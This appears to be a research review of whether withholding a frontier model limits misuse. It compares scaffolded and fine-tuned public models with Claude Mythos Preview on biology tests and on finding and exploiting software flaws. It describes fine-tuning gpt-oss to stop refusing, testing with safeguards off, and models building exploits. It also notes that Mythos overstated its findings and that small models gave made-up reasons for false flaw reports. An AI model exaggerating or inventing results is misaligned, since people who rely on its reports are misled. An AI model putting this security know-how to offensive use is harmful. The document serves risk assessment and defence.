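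Researchers have since applied the measure to newer methods. Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much more initial training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, an early model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. On three science and maths tests, the gain from early reasoning models was equivalent to using roughly ten times the training computation. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, Epoch AI trained small versions of GPT-2 with and without various improvements to the training algorithm to test whether some of them help only in large models.

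Both of these later studies measure improvements that a developer makes during training, which differ somewhat from what an outsider can add to a finished model. The 2023 figures probably overstate what the same techniques would add today, because developers now train models to reason step by step and use tools before releasing them. An outsider gains less by adding a web browser to a model that already knows how to use one. Davidson and colleagues concluded that protective measures should apply somewhat below the level considered dangerous, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures.

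### Harnesses that stronger models wrote for a weaker one

Building a good scaffold used to require a skilled engineer. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a strong AI model could do the job instead. They gave each "builder" model a workspace, access to a weaker "target" model and 195 sample questions with answers. The builder could write any software around the target (a "harness") but couldn't retrain it. The researchers then ran the finished harness on 3,900 questions, most of which the builder had never seen.

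The main target was GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model that averaged 0.488 across four tests when asked directly. Over 57 runs with different models building the harness, its average was 0.763, and every run beat the unaided score. The best run, with a harness built by GPT-5.5, reached 0.912, compared with 0.619 for the full-sized GPT-5.4 without a harness. The best harness also took GPT-5.4-mini past OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on all four tests. Even harnesses that GPT-5.4-mini wrote for itself raised its score by between 0.17 and 0.22, though stronger builders did better.

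All four tests are about theory of mind. A question describes who saw what, and the model has to work out what a character believes or wants. Many of the questions follow a pattern, and the harness builders wrote ordinary programs to answer them. In the best run, code and fixed rules answered 86% of the questions without relying on GPT-5.4-mini's own reasoning. In another run, which scored 0.879, they answered essentially all of them. Runs in which code handled more of the questions tended to score higher.

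Much of the improvement comes from the harness, and it depends on the task being regular enough for a program to solve. On one test, where characters hold beliefs about other characters' beliefs, the best harnesses were nearly perfect on the simplest questions but got only 70% right at four levels of nesting.

Working out what a character in a story believes is not a dangerous capability, and there are good reasons to doubt that the gains would fully carry over to dangerous ones. The builders had sample questions with correct answers, and the real test used the same formats. An attacker looking for an unknown flaw in a hospital's software has no answer key, and the next flaw may look nothing like the last one. But attackers do have some of the same advantages as the builders. They can hand parts of the work to existing programs and automatically check whether an exploit runs.

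The study's clearest lesson for withholding is that someone can now make a weak model more capable without being or hiring a scaffolding specialist. Users could already rent many of the builder models, and once a builder has written a harness, anyone with a copy can run it on a cheaper model.

### OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning of gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. It couldn't take them back, so before the release its researchers tried to find out how dangerous other people could make the larger one. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking.

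They imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, good training software and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. For biology, they trained the model on specialist questions and on using a web browser. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag challenges, competition puzzles in which the player has to break into a system to find hidden text.

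The researchers compared the results with the best open-weight models of the time (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with OpenAI's closed model o3. For biology, they tested a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to represent what attackers might get out of a hosted service. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" threshold in its safety framework. In biology, a model reaches High if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

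Fine-tuning raised the biology scores substantially. Much of the increase came because the model stopped refusing and used the browser. The fine-tuned model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge but did worse than o3 on the other internal biology tests. It was worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory protocols. On four outside tests run with SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, it performed about as well as o3 on average and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser.

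Hacking scores on professional-level challenges rose slightly, within the margin of error, and stayed below o3's. In simulated networks, where an attacker has to chain many steps together, no model succeeded without hints. Most failures came less from gaps in hacking knowledge than from managing time badly, misusing tools and giving up too early on promising approaches. The model had already had extensive general training in such skills before the study began.

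Having the model answer biology questions many times and taking the most common answer did not improve its results, and other methods of drawing out more hacking ability added at most four percentage points. Extrapolating from their results, Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. An attacker searching open-source code at home could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed on a live network probably could not.

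The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes two questions OpenAI asked before releasing the model. The first was whether attackers could fine-tune it to reach the High capability level in biology and chemistry or in hacking. OpenAI's internal safety advisory group concluded that they could not. The second was whether the release would significantly advance what open-weight models could do in biology. On most tests, another open-weight model already scored at or near the same level. Wallace and colleagues reported that their findings contributed to the decision to release.

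Wallace and colleagues acknowledged a flaw in their relative comparison. They fine-tuned their own model but not the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what the rivals could do in the worst case. Correcting this would make gpt-oss look safer under the availability rule, but it would also mean that open-weight models were more dangerous in absolute terms than the study showed. To guard against the ratchet, the researchers advised developers to weigh absolute risk as well as marginal risk.

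The worst case could also be worse than the one the study tested. Its scaffolds were simple, its training data was fairly small, and it had no training examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. It also didn't test restoring the hazardous biology material that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. The study seems to have been a serious attempt to find the ceiling for August 2025, which a better-equipped attacker, or the same attacker with tools from a year later, could exceed.

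### Biology tests since gpt-oss

Released models have become considerably better at biology since then. In April 2026 SecureBio tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5 shortly before its release, with the service's biological filters switched off. It scored 52.0% on a test of 322 practical virology questions, higher than any model SecureBio had tested before. It also outscored every human expert who had taken the test, though experts often answered only a selection of the questions. One other model, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, had already outscored all the experts.

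*ABC-Bench* (2026) comes closer to testing practical work than question-and-answer tests do, because it gives models tools and asks them to complete tasks that combine biology with programming. Leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In a separate laboratory trial, o4-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025, wrote instructions that a robot used to assemble pieces of DNA. This procedure is routine and far from a weapon, but the trial shows that an older, cheaper model could already carry a task through to a physical result.

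*DRYLAB-Bench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how much specialised biological software adds to what models can do. The researchers gave 15 open-weight and closed models 30 hazardous design tasks and compared the answers with existing laboratory measurements, so nobody had to make the designs. The score is how many standard deviations more dangerous a design is than the average one already measured. The models averaged 0.359 on their own and 0.475 with the software and several rounds of revision. The share of designs in the most dangerous tenth rose only from 21.4% to 23.5%.

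That is a modest gain, and the models showed most of the measured ability without tools. The highest score without tools was 0.52, from an open-weight model. Wang and colleagues ran the models at low reasoning effort where they could, so the scores may understate what a determined user would get. However, a design that looks dangerous in a database is still far from being a working pathogen.

Closed and open-weight models differ more in their safeguards than in their abilities. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, SecureBio found that the most cautious model refused almost all the dangerous questions, while the best open-weight model refused fewer than half. It also estimated that closed models were about four months ahead of open-weight ones in capability. If that estimate held for virology, open-weight models would have reached GPT-5.5's April level by about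 August.

These tests do not establish whether a novice could use such a model to make a weapon, which is what the thresholds are about. None of them repeats OpenAI's worst-case fine-tuning on a 2026 open-weight model. At least one public model, Opus 5.5, has reached a biological threshold by its developer's assessment.

### Whether the withheld model gains as much

Any method that improves a released model could also improve a withheld one. If both improve by the same amount, the stronger model stays just as far ahead, so showing that a weaker model can be improved provides little evidence about whether withholding is pointless. The strength of this objection depends on how much each model gains.

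Let w be the weaker model's unaided score and s the stronger model's, and let g_w and g_s be what each gains from the same kind of help. The weaker model with help overtakes the stronger one without it if g_w is greater than s − w. When both have help, the gap between them is

(s − w) − (g_w − g_s)

so it shrinks only if the weaker model gains more. Three of the studies tested both sides.

| Study | Weaker side, alone → with help | Stronger side, alone → with help | Gap, alone → with help |
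|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues: GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash, average over five builders | 0.488 → 0.750 | 0.761 → 0.871 | 0.273 → 0.121 |
| *NIBench*: best open-weight and best closed score | 0.658 → 0.845 | 0.949 → 0.994 | 0.291 → 0.149 |
| *BioStudyBench*: average open-weight and average closed model | 26% → 70% | 40% → 89% | 14 → 19 points |

Weaker models with enhancements clearly outperformed stronger models without them only in *BioStudyBench*. The enhancement there was access to data, which general ability could not replace because a model could not recall the results of a study it had never seen. Even the weakest open-weight model with data scored 56%, compared with 51% for the best closed model without it. But the closed models gained more from the data, so the gap between open and closed models widened when both had it.

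In the harness study, GPT-5.4-mini outperformed an unaided Gemini 3.5 Flash when it used harnesses from three of the five builders. Harnesses narrowed the gap between the models because Gemini, the stronger one, had fewer mistakes left to fix. In nine of 20 comparisons on individual tests, the harness made Gemini worse by interfering with answers it would have got right. With a harness designed by people, the two models scored 0.939 and 0.941.

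Part of that convergence comes from the tests, because scores cannot exceed 1. Two models that answer nearly every question in a fixed set correctly may still differ greatly on harder ones. Hacking has no such ceiling in practice, since there is always better-defended software to attack.

A more basic reason that weaker models gain more from scaffolds is that strong models can, in effect, already do some of what a scaffold does. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) examined whether a model could learn to do without its scaffold. Models of the same size as the original performed worse than the scaffolded version, but larger models, or models allowed to reason for longer, narrowed or closed the gap. The paper also explains mathematically why scaffolds help, showing that a scaffold can carry out some searches that a model answering in a few steps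 cannot. This result depends on an unproved but standard kind of assumption in complexity theory.

The objection doesn't apply to an absolute threshold, because a released model crosses it once users improve it enough, whatever happens to the withheld model. But it does affect estimates of how much withholding helps. Suppose users raise a released model to 65 on the invented scale, while the withheld model scores 90 and would reach 95 with the same help. Attackers who obtained the withheld model would add that help too, so withholding it keeps them 30 points lower. Comparing the improved released model with the withheld model as its developer tested it would put the benefit at only 25 points.

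When success is easy to check, spending more on a weaker model can close part of the remaining gap. On the Firefox test, Mythos Preview had a roughly 90-fold lead over Opus 4.6 but was five times as expensive. If both models had the same number of attempts, used similar amounts of computation on each and kept succeeding at the same rate, an exploit from Opus 4.6 would cost about 18 times as much as one from Mythos Preview. That might be too expensive for a criminal gang but not for a government. Spending more would not help with exploits that the weaker model can't find however often it tries.

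## Whether released models matched Claude Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting software flaws

Anthropic described several of the flaws that Mythos Preview had found after the software's makers fixed them, so outsiders could test whether models already on sale would find them too. Within two days of the April announcement, the security company AISLE reported that small, cheap models could do much of the same work. If this held for the whole process of breaking into software, withholding Mythos Preview had kept little from attackers.

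The job has several stages, and a model can be good at one and poor at another. Fort, in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, AISLE's account of its tests, lists five:

- Scanning means going through a codebase, which may hold hundreds of thousands of files, to pick out the parts worth examining.
- Spotting means recognising what is wrong in a given piece of code.
- Sorting means separating real flaws from false alarms and judging how serious they are.
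- Patching means repairing the flaw correctly.
- Exploit building means turning the flaw into a working attack.

Attackers can skip patching. Defenders need the first four stages but can often skip the fifth, building an exploit, because attackers can't use a flaw once it is repaired.

### Spotting a flaw in isolated code

Fort, AISLE's founder, extracted the functions (self-contained blocks of code) containing two of the flaws Anthropic had showcased. Eight small or cheap models, most of them open-weight, received the code in a single request, with no tools.

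One flaw had been in the file-sharing code of FreeBSD, an operating system common on servers, for 17 years. It was a well-known type of error in which a program copies in more data than it has reserved space for. All eight models spotted it. The smallest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, uses only 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost $0.11 per million tokens (word fragments).

The other was the 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw, which depends on how arithmetic on network counters behaves in an extreme case. Grades on this flaw ran from A+ to F. gpt-oss-120b explained the whole flaw and Kimi K2 most of it, but Qwen3 32B, which had correctly rated the FreeBSD flaw as critical, called the OpenBSD code "robust". Rankings changed again on a short piece of code that looked vulnerable but wasn't. The small gpt-oss-20b assessed it correctly, while the larger gpt-oss-120b and many expensive closed models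 did not.

Fort concluded that the system around a model matters more than the model. AISLE sells such a system, so the conclusion favors its product, although the company published its transcripts for others to check. Fort acknowledged that the tests gave models the right function, sometimes with hints, so the results were an upper bound on what the models would achieve in a fully autonomous scan. The OpenBSD prompt gave a large hint by telling the models to consider the arithmetic that causes the flaw. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, a review by a penetration tester (someone who breaks into systems to test their security), quotes this prompt.

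Another vendor, the code-scanning company Semgrep, repeated the exercise without the hints, running each of five models eight times (*Needles and haystacks*, 2026). Given only the function, Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro recognised the FreeBSD flaw every time, and the Chinese model Qwen 3.6-plus did so in seven runs. In the OpenBSD test, Opus 4.6 named all three elements of the flaw in one run and two of them in the other seven, while Gemini missed the flaw in all eight.

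Released models could therefore already spot a simple, serious flaw and partly explain a subtle one, but someone had to know which few dozen lines of code to show them.

### From a function to a whole file

When Semgrep gave the same models the entire file, they performed much worse. GPT-5.4 reported the FreeBSD flaw as its main finding in two of eight runs. Opus 4.6 mentioned the right function in seven runs, but only after reporting something else. It missed the OpenBSD flaw in all eight runs.

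A simple scaffold restored much of the models' lost performance. Vidoc Security's *We Reproduced Anthropic's Mythos Findings With Public Models* used GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 in OpenCode, a free coding agent. People chose the file, and the model planned how to divide it into chunks. A separate copy of the model then examined each chunk and could open other files to check suspected flaws.

In all three runs with this method, both models found the FreeBSD flaw and a flaw in how the Botan cryptography library decides which certificates to trust. Opus 4.6 also found the OpenBSD flaw in all three runs, while GPT-5.4 never did. Both models only partly identified two further flaws, in the video software FFmpeg and the cryptography library wolfSSL. In wolfSSL, the best run noticed a missing check in the right place but misunderstood its purpose. Scanning a file cost less than $30. Vidoc Security, which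 also sells security tools, did not try to build exploits.

A university test was less encouraging for released models. In *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery*, David and Gervais (2026) tested three models on six flaws linked to Mythos Preview, giving them the right files, tools for reading code and three attempts at each flaw. The models found the assigned flaw in six of 54 attempts. GPT-5.5 found it five times, a model labelled Claude Opus 4.7 found it once, and Kimi K2 never found it. The Claude result deserves little weight because the model identifier in the paper dates from May 2025, which suggests a much older Claude was tested. The models reported a suspected flaw in nearly every attempt, 53 in total. These were usually plausible and in the right file, but the models settled on them too early.

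| Test | What the model received | FreeBSD flaw | OpenBSD flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISLE, eight models | The function, with context or hints | 8 of 8 models | 1 of 8 in full |
| Semgrep, Opus 4.6 | The function, no hints | 8 of 8 runs | 1 of 8 in full, 7 in part |
| Semgrep, Opus 4.6 | The whole file | 0 of 8 as main finding | 0 of 8 |
| Vidoc Security, Opus 4.6 | The file, which the model split into chunks | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
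| Vidoc Security, GPT-5.4 | The file, which the model split into chunks | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |
| David and Gervais, GPT-5.5 | The whole file, with tools for reading code | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 |

The rows for Opus 4.6 are the most informative because the same model went from never finding the OpenBSD flaw in a file to finding it every time, apparently because it worked through the file in small pieces. The two companies also used different prompts and scoring, so splitting up the file may not explain the whole change. The result still suggests that a scaffold can automate some of the narrowing that AISLE did by hand.

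None of these tests ran Mythos Preview under the same conditions as the released models. They also used only flaws that Mythos Preview was known or thought to have found, possibly after many attempts. A released model that misses one of these flaws in three tries is not necessarily worse, because Mythos Preview might miss it in three tries too. Choosing flaws this way also leaves out any that a released model would have found but Mythos Preview would have missed.

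### Scanning whole codebases

Searching an entire codebase is harder to test, because nobody knows how many flaws there are to find. AISLE later built a scaffold that narrowed the search itself, and rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw with cheap models such as GPT-5.4-nano. It made no such claim for the OpenBSD flaw, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*

Luo, Zafar and colleagues (2026) tested scanning more systematically in *Code-Augur*. In their scaffold, a model reviews each part of a program. Whenever it judges some code safe, it must add a check to the program that tests the assumption behind that judgement. A fuzzer then runs the program on many automatically generated inputs to try to make the check fail. If the check fails, either the code has a flaw or the model has misunderstood it, and the model investigates which.

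The researchers ran this scaffold with the open-weight model DeepSeek V4 Pro on two collections of real software. Together they found 100 flaws on average, both known and new. The closed model Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 80 with Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent. An audit cost $2.19 on average with the scaffold and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and $16.04 with Claude Code and Sonnet 4.6. The scaffold also found 22 new flaws in widely used open-source projects, and developers had confirmed or fixed 16 of them.

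That is good evidence that a better scaffold can more than make up for a weaker model when scanning for flaws. But Sonnet 4.6 is much weaker than Mythos Preview, and the share of flaws found differed between the two collections. DeepSeek with the new scaffold found 29 of the 39 flaws that competition organisers had planted in one collection, but only nine of the 24 recently disclosed flaws in the other.

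AISLE's record on live software allows a more direct comparison with Mythos Preview. In *"Mythos" at Home, and It's Called AISLE*, Fort counts the flaws that each project's maintainers publicly credited to AISLE and Anthropic. By June 2026, each company had three credits in FreeBSD. AISLE found its three after the flaw Anthropic had showcased was fixed. OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, disclosed 23 flaws in three releases between September 2025 and April 2026, and AISLE had found 20 of them. In the April release, AISLE had five credits and Anthropic had one, for a flaw that AISLE had reported 63 days earlier.

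Fort claims parity with Mythos Preview at finding flaws, but explicitly not at writing exploits. The credits partly support the claim about finding flaws, but they do not show how much either company spent or how hard it looked at a given project, and many of Anthropic's findings were still confidential. AISLE's system also includes fine-tuned models and the work of security specialists, so an attacker would need some of that expertise to copy it.

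### The curl scans

curl, a program that transfers data over networks, has more than 20 billion installations, and its maintainers had already checked it with several AI tools before Mythos Preview arrived. According to Stenberg (2026), in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*, those tools, AISLE's among them, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in eight to ten months, including perhaps a dozen or more confirmed security flaws.

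In May 2026, someone with access to Mythos Preview used it to scan curl's 178,000 lines of code for the project. The resulting report listed five "confirmed" security flaws. The maintainers accepted one, of low severity. Three others were false alarms, and the fifth was an ordinary bug. The report also described about 20 bugs that it did not class as security flaws, and hardly any of these were false alarms. Stenberg, curl's lead developer, concluded that the excitement about the model was "primarily marketing", but he acknowledged that earlier tools had easier bugs to find.

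Later discoveries in curl undermine the defence that Mythos Preview had almost nothing left to find there. Paganini's *Curl Fixes a 25-Year-Old Bug in Its Largest CVE Release Yet* (2026) reports that curl fixed 18 security flaws in one June release, including one that was 25 years old, and that AISLE had found six of them. In late August Stenberg wrote that Mythos could find nothing more and that OpenAI's Codex Security listed no flaws. Within days AISLE had found another six, according to Fort's *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*. By the October release curl had 22 flaws waiting to be fixed, one of them significant, according to Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities*.

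However, the two efforts were unequal. The May result came from a single scan, while AISLE itself says that Stenberg's post set off a wave of research on curl. Many groups searching for weeks should find more than one scan does. Still, the episode shows that a clean report from Mythos did not mean the code was free of flaws, and that a system built on available models could find real flaws that Mythos had missed in very heavily tested software.

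### The rise in recorded flaws

Firefox fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, 271 of them attributable to Mythos Preview, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026), a review of the public evidence, counted high- and critical-severity flaws at 21 notable organisations. The count was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May.

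That coincides with the release of Mythos Preview to partners, but it also coincides with a surge of money. To a first approximation,

flaws found = spending on the search × flaws found per dollar

A better model finds more flaws for the same spending, but Project Glasswing's usage credits and OpenAI's Daybreak initiative also increased spending on searches. With models no more productive than the old ones, organisations would find 3.6 times as many flaws if they spent 3.6 times as much, or somewhat more if the easy flaws ran out. The totals therefore don't show whether the increase came from better models or more spending, and Epoch AI concluded that it was unclear how much better Mythos Preview was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

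XBOW, a company that sells automated penetration tests, ran Mythos Preview, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 in XBOW's own agent against web applications with known flaws. It counted a success only when the agent proved that it could exploit the flaw. *Mythos for Offensive Security* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview missed 42% fewer cases than Opus 4.6, and 55% fewer when both could read the source code. The gap between Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 was smaller. Mythos Preview was the most accurate model XBOW had seen for a given number of tokens, but it cost so much to run that another model could often do better on the same budget by working for longer.

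For web applications, someone without access to Mythos Preview could get comparable results from a released model. Mythos Preview had a larger advantage when working from source code alone, which is how Project Glasswing partners mostly used it.

### Telling real flaws from false alarms

Two days after the April announcement, AISLE added a test prompted by a reader, giving six models the repaired version of the FreeBSD function three times each. Only gpt-oss-120b identified it as safe every time. Qwen3 32B was right twice and Mistral's Codestral once. The other three, including gpt-oss-20b, reported a flaw in every run and gave made-up reasons for it.

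This matters far more in a scan than in a test on one function, because nearly all code is sound. Suppose a codebase has 10,000 functions, ten of them flawed, and a model flags all ten along with 5% of the sound ones. It produces about 510 reports, of which 2% are real. If it wrongly flags only 0.1% of the sound functions, it produces about 20 reports, and half are real. Somebody has to check them, so

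cost per real flaw = (computing cost + number of reports × cost of checking one) / number of real flaws

In a hypothetical example, two models each find 10 real flaws, and each report costs $100 to check. The first model uses $500 of computing and makes 510 reports, so it costs $5,150 per real flaw. The second uses $2,500 of computing but makes only 20 reports, so it costs $450 per real flaw. A model that is cheap to run and spots every flaw can therefore cost more overall, because people have to check its false reports.

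Mythos Preview seems to have been good at distinguishing real flaws from false alarms. It could often confirm a suspected flaw by building an exploit, which Epoch AI thinks partly explains its low rate of false alarms. Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* gives the largest count. By 22 May, the model had flagged 23,019 possible flaws in 281 open-source projects. Outside firms had reviewed 1,900 of them and found that 1,726 (90.8%) were real. The rate could be lower among the unreviewed flaws if Anthropic sent the most promising cases for review first.

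Claude Mythos Preview was not better than released models in every respect. XBOW found that it rejected false alarms better than many of its predecessors but sometimes rejected real flaws because the evidence did not meet its criteria exactly. It also tended to overstate the practical importance of its findings. Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reports that security vendors consistently got the best results when experienced researchers checked such models' output.

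In August 2026 Semgrep ran Mythos on four codebases containing 144 confirmed examples of one common web flaw that lets a user open someone else's records by changing an identifier. Semgrep's *We benchmarked A LOT of models, here’s how they compare to Mythos* (2026) gives precision, the share of a model's reports that were real flaws, and recall, the share of the real flaws that it found.

| Model | Precision | Recall |
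|---|---|---|
| Mythos | 80.0% | 13.9% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 76.5% | 38.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 83.3% | 29.4% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight, better of two runs) | 76.3% | 24.4% |
| GLM 5.2 (open-weight) | 82.6% | 16.0% |

Mythos came fifth of 17 on precision and fifteenth on recall in Semgrep's test. A model that anyone could download did better on both measures for $4.29 a run, but this does not establish that released models had overtaken Mythos, because the test conditions differed. Mythos was available only inside Anthropic's own security product, which looks for many kinds of flaw at once, and Semgrep scored its answers by a different method. Semgrep also did not specify which version of Mythos the product used. Its most useful result is that the recall of another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, varied 6.5-fold across three scaffolds, one of which put it below Mythos.

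By August, several released models appear to have been about as precise as Mythos on this one kind of flaw. Most of the small models AISLE tested in April were far from reliable, even on a function they had already seen in its broken form.

### Patching

Nobody has compared the models at fixing flaws as closely as at finding them. In AISLE's April test, gpt-oss-120b proposed essentially the same fix for the OpenBSD flaw that OpenBSD's developers had made, although it had been shown the flawed function. AISLE also wrote the fix for the OpenSSL flaw that it and Anthropic both found. Stenberg says AI tools can often supply a patch, but it usually doesn't fix the problem completely.

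At the patching stage, people were a tighter constraint than model capability. Maintainers had received 1,596 reports from Anthropic's open-source scan by 22 May, and 97 of these had led to a finished fix. A defender with a released model that writes adequate patches may therefore be hardly worse off than one with Mythos Preview, since both must wait for a maintainer to review and accept the change. Attackers benefit from this delay regardless of which model found the flaw.

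### Building exploits

Mythos Preview was clearly ahead at exploiting flaws. In its April tests, AISLE only asked models to describe how someone might exploit the FreeBSD flaw. Most gave sensible outlines, but none found Mythos Preview's solution to the hardest practical problem, and nobody tested the alternatives they proposed. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* covered the AISLE and Vidoc Security studies together, but its headline goes further than either study, because neither built an exploit.

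*Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), published by Anthropic, reports three tests that required working exploits for real, public software flaws.

ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in V8, the engine that runs web pages' code in Chrome. Every model works in the same scaffold for up to 300 turns, and a program scores how much control the model gains. Across two versions of the test, Mythos Preview gained full control of the engine's process on 21 flaws. No other model did so in the shared scaffold, and only one did with a proprietary scaffold, on two flaws.

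ExploitGym tests whether models can exploit 898 flaws in V8, the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system) and other software. With some standard defences switched off and two hours for each task, Mythos Preview exploited 157 of the intended flaws and Opus 4.6 exploited 15. The designers estimated that only 60% to 70% of the flaws could be exploited, so Mythos Preview succeeded on roughly a quarter of the exploitable ones.

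SCONE-bench has 12 flawed smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. In simulation, Mythos Preview exploited all 12 and took a total of $35 million, about 75% more than the next-best model.

Anthropic ran the trials of its own models, and it had an interest in showing that Mythos Preview was worth withholding. But academic teams designed ExploitBench and ExploitGym, and ExploitBench co-author Seunghyun Lee reviewed the transcripts one by one. He compared Mythos Preview to a "fairly competent" security researcher, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits*. ExploitBench does not test whether a model can find a new flaw or turn an exploit into a complete attack.

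Epoch AI combined about fifteen hacking tests, most of them about exploits, into a single index and fitted a trend to earlier models. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of that trend, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. GPT-5.5, which was available to the public, was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five. The intervals overlap, so the size of the gap is uncertain. According to Epoch AI, some observers had seen no gap because some tests used an early version of Mythos Preview that was close to GPT-5.5, and others were too easy for both models to show a difference.

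Released models could build some exploits, and the scaffold affected how many. *Evaluating Coding Agents on Kernel Exploit Generation* (2026) ran Sonnet 4.6 in two scaffolds on 70 matched tasks, with the same tools and call budget. The model solved 31 tasks in Claude Code and 20 in OpenCode. If the scaffolds were equally good, chance would produce a gap that large about 3.5% of the time. On 20 further Windows tasks, where the model did not start with a program that triggered the flaw, it failed every time in both scaffolds. This was roughly the limit for a mid-priced released model, which could finish some exploits from a good starting point but could not do the whole job on harder targets.

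Models on public sale later closed the gap with Mythos Preview, at least in underlying ability. On CyScenarioBench, which tests complete attacks, Epoch AI lists Mythos Preview at 29.2% and Mythos 5 at 36.7%. Opus 5.5 later reached 67.6% with its safeguards off, although Anthropic may have changed the test conditions in between. Filters on Opus 5.5 keep the public from using this ability.

### What a fair comparison would hold equal

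By the spring of 2026, released models had crossed the threshold for spotting serious flaws in code that someone had already narrowed down. With good scaffolds, they could also find unknown flaws in large, well-tested projects, though probably not as reliably as Mythos Preview when working from source code. Results on sorting flaws were mixed, and patching remains largely unmeasured. Released models had not crossed the threshold for building reliable exploits against defended software. An attacker who stole Mythos Preview in April would have gained most in building such exploits, and withholding the model protected the public mainly against them.

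A firmer verdict would require testing the models under the same conditions, starting with the budget. Equal budgets can mean equal turns, time, tokens or money, and the choice can change which model wins. Mythos Preview led by a wide margin when ExploitBench limited turns and when XBOW counted tokens, but not when XBOW counted dollars. Money is the better measure of risk because attackers have to pay for their runs, provided the total includes failed runs. David and Gervais distinguish the cost of one successful run from the cost of the whole search, and ask testers to state in advance when they will stop.

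Testers can equalize scaffolding in two ways. They can put every model in the same scaffold, as ExploitBench does, to isolate the model's contribution. Or they can give each model the best scaffold available for it, which shows what a competent attacker could achieve and is closer to what a decision about withholding depends on. Testers should report both results, since scaffolding alone produced a 6.5-fold difference, larger than most of the differences between models.

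Every model should receive the same hints, including which file or function to examine. The flaws should come from a source that gives no model an advantage. SCONE-bench, for example, uses flaws disclosed after all the models finished training.

Tests should count false alarms separately. David and Gervais recommend including code with no known flaws, so that a model gains nothing by flagging everything. How heavily to penalise a false alarm depends on whether the test represents a defender's work or an attacker's. A volunteer who maintains curl must read every report, but an attacker needs only one working flaw and can have a program test each suspected flaw for a crash and discard the failures unread. A released model that raises too many false alarms to be much use to defenders could therefore still be good enough for attackers.

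## How long a withheld capability stays out of public reach

Withholding Mythos Preview could keep its exploit-building ability from attackers only until someone else released a comparable model. The length of that delay depends on where else attackers can get the same ability.

The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance at the frontier, meaning in the most capable model of the day, and its appearance in a given class of released models. It varies with the class:

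- The lag to a rival's public service ends when another company sells access to a comparable model. Attackers benefit only if they can get past that company's filters.
- The lag to an open-weight model ends when anyone can download a comparable model and strip out its safeguards.
- The lag to a cheap model ends when a comparable model costs so little to run that ordinary criminals can use it on many targets.

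The time bought runs out with whichever release first gives attackers usable access, or earlier if someone steals the withheld model.

### Rival services

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a 32-step simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. A human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. Mythos Preview was the first model to do so, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) reported that within about four months, four publicly released closed models had also completed it, the best of them in six or seven out of ten attempts.

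Some of those four may be Anthropic's own, since Fable 5 went on sale in June. But OpenAI was close behind anyway, and by late June its specialised hacking model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, beat Mythos 5 on key tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). The official testers switched off the US models' filters, which the public versions keep, so these results show how fast rivals caught up but not how soon attackers could use the rivals' models.

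### Open-weight models

Filters can't protect an open-weight model in this way, so the lag to open weights matters more for misuse. In July 2026 AISI published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which compared models on 70 narrow tasks, with five attempts at each. Each task tests a single hacking skill, at a level from novice to expert. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, did about as well as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI's internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had found a lag of 6 to 10 months.

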